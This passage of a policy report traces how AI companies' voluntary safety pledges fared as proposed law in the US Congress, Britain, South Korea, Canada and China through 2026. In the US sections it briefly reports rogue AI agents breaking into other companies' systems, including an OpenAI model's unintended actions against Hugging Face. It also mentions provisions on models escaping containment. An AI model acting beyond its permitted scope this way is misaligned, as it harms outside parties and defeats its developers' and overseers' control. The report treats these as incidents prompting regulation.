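2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that the evidence supports the order.
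3. A final order requires written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. This would let the government enforce something close to the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, though an official rather than the company would decide whether a model was too dangerous.

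These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would address part of Brookings' complaint about the "kill switch" used against Anthropic in June, because the bill provides published criteria, deadlines and an appeal. An administration could still restrict a model for other reasons, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

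The bill's preemption clause would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. A judge might ask whether "new" spares existing laws. The sponsors evidently didn't intend it to, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

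This ceiling was narrower than the one in the June draft. It left states free to regulate child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It also spared laws that apply to every business, so California could have continued its unfair competition suit against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also have enforced the federal rules. But the new ceiling was permanent, while the one in the June draft had a time limit.

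The bill would also have preempted state law before its own requirements took effect. It sets no delay for preemption, but it gives large developers a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. If it had become law on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement in January 2028, and California's duty to publish and follow a framework would have lapsed. No company would have needed a federal audit or framework until July 2028.

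The bill gives whistleblowers less protection than the June draft did. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the earlier protections the draft's best-thought-out part and notes that none survived. The bill would let members of the public report incidents in confidence but would not protect employees who did so from dismissal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, made the same criticism in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

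### September in the Senate

After a summer of incidents with rogue agents, senators of both parties wanted to be seen acting. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bipartisan bill might appear within a week. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators' draft would have imposed a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

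A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing an aide and a lobbyist, that senators were debating whether the secretary of commerce could demand proof that developers were taking such steps. That power would have closed the largest gap in SB 53, because a company that deleted a safeguard from its framework would still have had to show that releasing a model without it was reasonable.

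Campaign groups wanted federal duties for AI companies that left states free to go further. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Encode AI wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor. The letter, published by ARI (2026), called the companies' recent commitments to transparency a step forward but "ultimately only voluntary". Senator Adam Schiff of California similarly called for legislation when he discussed a proposal to place independent monitors inside AI companies. He called the proposal one of the most promising suggestions and said that legislation would have to make it a requirement for every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

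Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a separate bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another measure would have had the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, came closest to getting a decision from Congress. His bill would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 days under Trump's voluntary arrangement. Cruz blocked it on 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House accord. Warner was trying to pass the bill without a recorded vote, which a single senator can prevent, so Cruz's objection doesn't show what a majority wanted.

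Cruz would probably have objected even without the accord, since he had led the Senate's push for the moratorium more than a year earlier. The coincidence of dates is therefore weaker evidence that the accord forestalled legislation than it appears. A better test is whether senators who had been willing to legislate lost interest afterwards. The stronger bills that followed in November and December suggest that many did not.

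### Anthropic's draft and the terms companies want

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Safety advocates found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the main differences:

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
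| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The commerce secretary issues an order, and a court can review the final one | The Commerce Department must first persuade a court |
| Federal standards for evaluators | The under secretary writes them | None allowed |
| State frontier laws | Preempted | Preempted, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

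Under self-certification, the developer chooses its evaluator, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The court procedure would also favour the developer. A judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the company, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available.

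Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. In June the government had forced it to withdraw two models under export rules, without published criteria, and it was also fighting the company in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, concluded that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. But the FRONTIER Act would guard against arbitrary officials with short time limits, a hearing and later review instead of a prior court order, which would allow the government to act within a day.

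Hashim credits the draft with improvements, namely good provisions on company security and ways of handling models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

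The companies that made the pledges do not appear to oppose a federal law outright. OpenAI had asked for one in June, and Schiff described the biggest companies as "clamoring for regulation". They now mostly try to shape the law, and they prefer a single national standard close to what they already do. Whether that dilutes regulation depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic's draft would have added compulsory outside evaluation in 49 states where no law requires it, but it was weaker than the bill already before Congress. If Hashim was right to fear that the draft would use up the political opportunity for something stronger, a weak statute can forestall a strong one, as a pledge can.

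### Bills that would keep stronger state laws

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The revised bill would set a federal minimum and no longer preempt stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement and California could add one.

The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy stressed that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards, so support for a floor is not confined to Democrats. The three published a draft on 2 December. Schiff introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, that week.

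*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
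| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet federal safety standards | Each advanced model needs approval |
| Party support | Democratic | Both parties | Democratic |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revision of a bill in committee | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest beyond what the companies promised. It would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. Apart from the power to issue emergency orders, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem.

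### What January could change

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and there is no sign that either has voted on it. Its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, are still talking, but Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision. The Great American AI Act never got past the draft stage, and neither the Senate negotiators' text nor Anthropic's draft has become the basis of a leading bill. Warner's bill remains blocked. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

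Democrats will then control Congress and choose which bills get hearings and votes, which favours bills that set a federal minimum over bills that bar stricter state laws. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so some Republicans will have to agree. Trump, who opposed new federal legislation in September, could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A compromise might bring back preemption, the concession that companies and many Republicans want most. If Congress couldn't agree, the state laws would stay in force.

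### Four tests for bills that are not yet law

The bills match the pledges well on frameworks, model reports and outside testing. The three latest bills also provide for holding back a dangerous model, the promise the states left out, but they give the final decision to the government.

The pledges influenced the wording mostly indirectly. The July FRONTIER Act repeats much of the language of the state laws, which drew on the companies' frameworks. The sponsors' public case relies more on the failure of voluntary promises. Jacobs objected that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break into other companies' systems, and wanted a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise". This fits the step in the ratchet where broken or inadequate promises give legislators a reason to act, but the attacks by rogue agents would have been a reason to legislate even without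 the pledges.

None of these bills is enforceable yet, because none has become law. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines and the power to suspend a model, which all the leading bills contain in some form, would go well beyond what any state can do.

Congress could harm the ratchet most by making its gains less permanent. If it passed a federal floor, the state laws would remain and the federal duties would be hard to repeal. If it passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the laws of California, New York and Illinois would fail the permanence test within a few years of adoption, although most of their content would survive as federal law. An outright moratorium on state AI laws, like the one the House passed in 2025, would remove the content as well.

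## Britain, South Korea, Canada and China: the same pledges, different outcomes

Four governments outside the United States and the EU also obtained pledges or hosted summits that produced them. Britain held the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. Canada negotiated its own voluntary code, and Chinese companies signed a domestic one. Of the four, only South Korea has since passed a law with safety duties for the largest models.

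### Britain: a bill that never appeared

At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that there were nine, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, does this testing but can't force a company to hand over a model.

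Both main parties considered making these promises compulsory. The Conservative government was rumoured to be working on a bill that observers expected to make them binding, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, promised a statutory code requiring companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. In its election manifesto that summer, Labour pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

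Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats, enough to pass AI legislation. Its first King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, was already vaguer. It said the government would "seek to establish the most appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but named no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle, by now technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. According to TechRepublic, a central aim was to make companies keep their voluntary agreements on testing. Supporters of the ratchet had imagined voluntary commitments becoming law in this way.

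Critics blamed Washington for the delay that followed. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, warned that ministers might be trying to align with the Trump administration. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, accused them of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". The timing fits, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. But ministers were also fighting the House of Lords over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which meant a longer wait.

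Britain also depends on models from abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain relative to the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. A minister might reasonably fear that a strict law would raise the British figure. But the gap between the British and EU figures is small, and the EU's AI law is only one possible reason for it.

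The voluntary system may have weakened the case for a law by working fairly well. The institute was getting access to important models without a law, so a bill would have brought only a modest gain and risked annoying the companies whose cooperation the institute relied on. If so, the voluntary commitments forestalled legislation, but no minister is on record as giving this reason.

### Parliament asks for a law and the government looks abroad

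The King's Speech of 2026 contained no AI bill either, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes. That September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a dedicated AI bill and a single regulator with power to punish. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that existing regulators can't test a system before release or block a release they consider too dangerous. The committee would ban some uses of AI and require prior approval for others.

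This committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up frontier models in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Several are missing legal counterparts to what companies had promised in Seoul, such as risk thresholds, evidence of safety before release and a power to halt deployment. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, while the committee wants the government to choose which risks are acceptable and answer to Parliament for the choice. It praised the AI Security Institute but warned that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

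Ministers did not rule out a law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this overstated English law. As Breese (2026) explains in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, a developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model in California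 and selling it in London.

The government did seek one binding power. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, leaving the details to secondary legislation after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith reads the clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. If Smith is right, this infrastructure law may give Britain some of the powers its AI bill was supposed to contain, though a run of cyberattacks did more to prompt it than the pledges did.

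Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the wider policy on 30 November. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
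- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on these lines. It is aiming for the leaders' summit in November 2027, although Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, for which the government has no timetable (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Ten days earlier, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee.

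On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release and said Britain should avoid measures that make American models harder to get, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This is a problem for the third guardrail, because independent experts can check only what a company chooses to show them if nobody can require the check.

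There is a serious argument for seeking international agreement before passing a British law, because the companies that build the most advanced models are mostly American or Chinese and a country of Britain's size has little hold over them. But Britain could try applying its rules to any covered developer that does business there, as the EU and California do. The international route also depends on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. If they hold out, a British law that has to wait for them could wait indefinitely. Even if Burnham succeeds on schedule, Britain will have a new set of principles four years after Bletchley and will still have to write the law.

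### South Korea: a law with a light penalty

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favour. It came into force on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, but it also regulates "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices and loan decisions, and requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

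South Korea's safety duties for large models apply above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which is set by government decree and matches California's. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Unlike developers in California, they don't have to publish a safety framework.

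The penalties are small. If a developer neglects these duties, the ministry can investigate and order it to correct the problem. A developer that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would matter little to a company that stood to gain $50 million from an early launch. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so no company could face one before January 2027.

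The Seoul commitments did not produce this law. Members of the Assembly had been proposing AI bills since 2020, and a subcommittee had approved a combined version in February 2023, before the White House pledges. That version lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, a week after the summit, and the next Assembly merged 19 new bills into the final text. The summit could still have influenced the clause on large models, which matches the first step of the Seoul procedure: assessing and reducing risk over a system's whole life. But the Act does not mention the commitments. Its compute threshold can't have come from them, because they contained none, and the Act leaves out the promises to name intolerable risks and to hold back a model that poses them. The country's AI Safety Institute is a clearer link between the summit and the Act. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced plans for it at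 the summit, it opened that November, and the Act gave it a legal basis.

South Korea has kept adding voluntary standards alongside the law. In August 2026 the government announced national AI ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts criticised the principles for having no legal force (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). The law's approach to large models isn't settled either. At a government seminar on 1 October, Choi Dae-seon of Soongsil University said the law's existing categories, including the one based on compute, couldn't adequately manage the risks of frontier AI. Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the Korean developer Upstage, argued that the country should catch up technically before considering a slowdown (Seo, 2026, *Securing safe frontier AI capability is a necessity, not a choice*, in Korean).

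The US export controls of June 2026, which briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most capable models, strengthened that view. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the presidential AI council, warned that such controls could return at any time and that South Korea must keep building its own models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Britain also depends on American models, and Reynolds treats this as a reason to avoid new rules.

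### Canada: a bridge to a law that died

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for breaching its main duties. When ChatGPT was released five months later, the bill had no provisions specific to general-purpose models.

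The Canadian government issued a voluntary code in September 2023, which it described as a measure to apply until the Act came into force. The code covers developers and operators of advanced generative systems. Signatories that release such systems to the public promise, among other things, to test them adversarially, provide a way to detect AI-made content, and have outsiders audit them before release. The audit promise is stricter than anything in the White House text. Cohere, Canada's best-known developer, signed. Tobi Lütke, head of the online shopping company Shopify, publicly refused, saying Canada needed builders more than referees.

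Two months later the minister proposed amendments to the bill that would have added duties for general-purpose systems, so the pledge did not stop the government from pursuing a law on the same subject. The bill failed in Parliament, where the governing Liberals had no majority and critics complained that it left too much to later regulations. A committee was still working through it when a dispute over government documents paralysed the Commons in the autumn of 2024. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended this and every other unfinished government bill.

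Canada's voluntary code stayed in place after the bill it was meant to lead to failed, and it had more than forty signatories by March 2025. No one is responsible for punishing companies that break it. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and would not reintroduce the bill in the same form. As of early December 2026, Canada appears not to have passed a replacement law covering frontier models.

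### China: binding rules first, safety pledges later

China regulated generative AI before any Chinese developer had signed an international safety pledge. Its rules, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to control illegal content. Many of these companies must also pass a security assessment and register before launch. These duties are enforceable, but they mainly concern the content that models produce.

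The pledges cover more of the severe risks. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, which sits under a research institute of China's industry ministry. They agreed to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. DeepSeek and Alibaba took part, although neither had joined the Seoul commitments. The text resembles Seoul's list of good practices more than its procedure for dangerous models, because the companies did not agree on thresholds for withholding a model.

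China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee published in September 2024 and expanded a year later, is also voluntary. The second version gives more attention to people losing control of AI. Chinese guidance of this kind can become more formal over time. The same committee issued security requirements for generative AI as a technical document in early 2024, and a year later they became a national standard, which companies use when they prepare for registration. This was a small step toward firmer rules, and it did not require a promise from companies.

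On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news outlet ifeng reported. This is only a plan, and the government dropped a general AI law from its legislative agenda in 2025 after listing it in 2023 and 2024. If a law does follow, it will be hard to tell whether the companies' pledge led to it, because officials back both.

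### The summits after Seoul

No later summit made the companies account for their promises. In Paris, where the safety frameworks were due, the hosts gave more attention to investment and public benefits than to severe risks. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. These aims are useful but don't build on the Seoul procedure. The Seoul commitments never formally lapsed, but the governments that had requested them stopped pursuing them.

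### What separated the countries that legislated

| | Bill under way when the pledges came? | Votes to pass it? | Domestic developers | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, since 2020 | Yes, across parties | Naver, Samsung, Upstage and others | Law in force, with small fines |
| Canada | Yes, since 2022 | No, minority government | Cohere | Bill died and the code remains |
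| Britain | None published | Yes, from July 2024 | No major independent one | No frontier AI law |
| China | Binding content rules, but no general AI bill | Not an obstacle | Many | Content rules binding, frontier safety mostly voluntary |

South Korea had both a bill and the votes to pass it. Canada lacked the votes, and Britain lacked a bill. The pledges seem to have done little to help either country get what it lacked. They were most likely to help in Britain, where the promised bill was about the pledges themselves, but the government did not produce it despite having a large majority.

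Having domestic AI developers doesn't explain the different outcomes. South Korea and Canada both had them, but only South Korea's bill became law. Such companies can make a law less likely by lobbying against it, or more likely by making a government less afraid of losing access to foreign models.

American pressure explains the British delay better than it explains the other outcomes. South Korea passed its Act, and Canada's bill died, in the last weeks before Trump returned to office. His policies may help explain why Canada didn't try again, but they can't have stalled a bill that had been in trouble for two years. South Korea might also have hesitated if it had voted six months later. China has little reason to loosen its rules to please Washington.

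Four countries that differ in so many ways are too few to show which of these factors matters most. Several explanations fit equally well, and one new law in Britain or Canada would break the pattern. The cases also aren't independent, since Britain and South Korea obtained the same promises from the same companies at the same summit. All four governments had pledges of some kind, so finding out whether a pledge makes a law more or less likely would require comparing them with similar countries that never obtained one. The four cases do rule out the strong version of the ratchet, in which a pledge is enough to bring about a law. The Canadian case also counts against a strong version of forestalling, since the government kept strengthening its bill after companies had signed the code.
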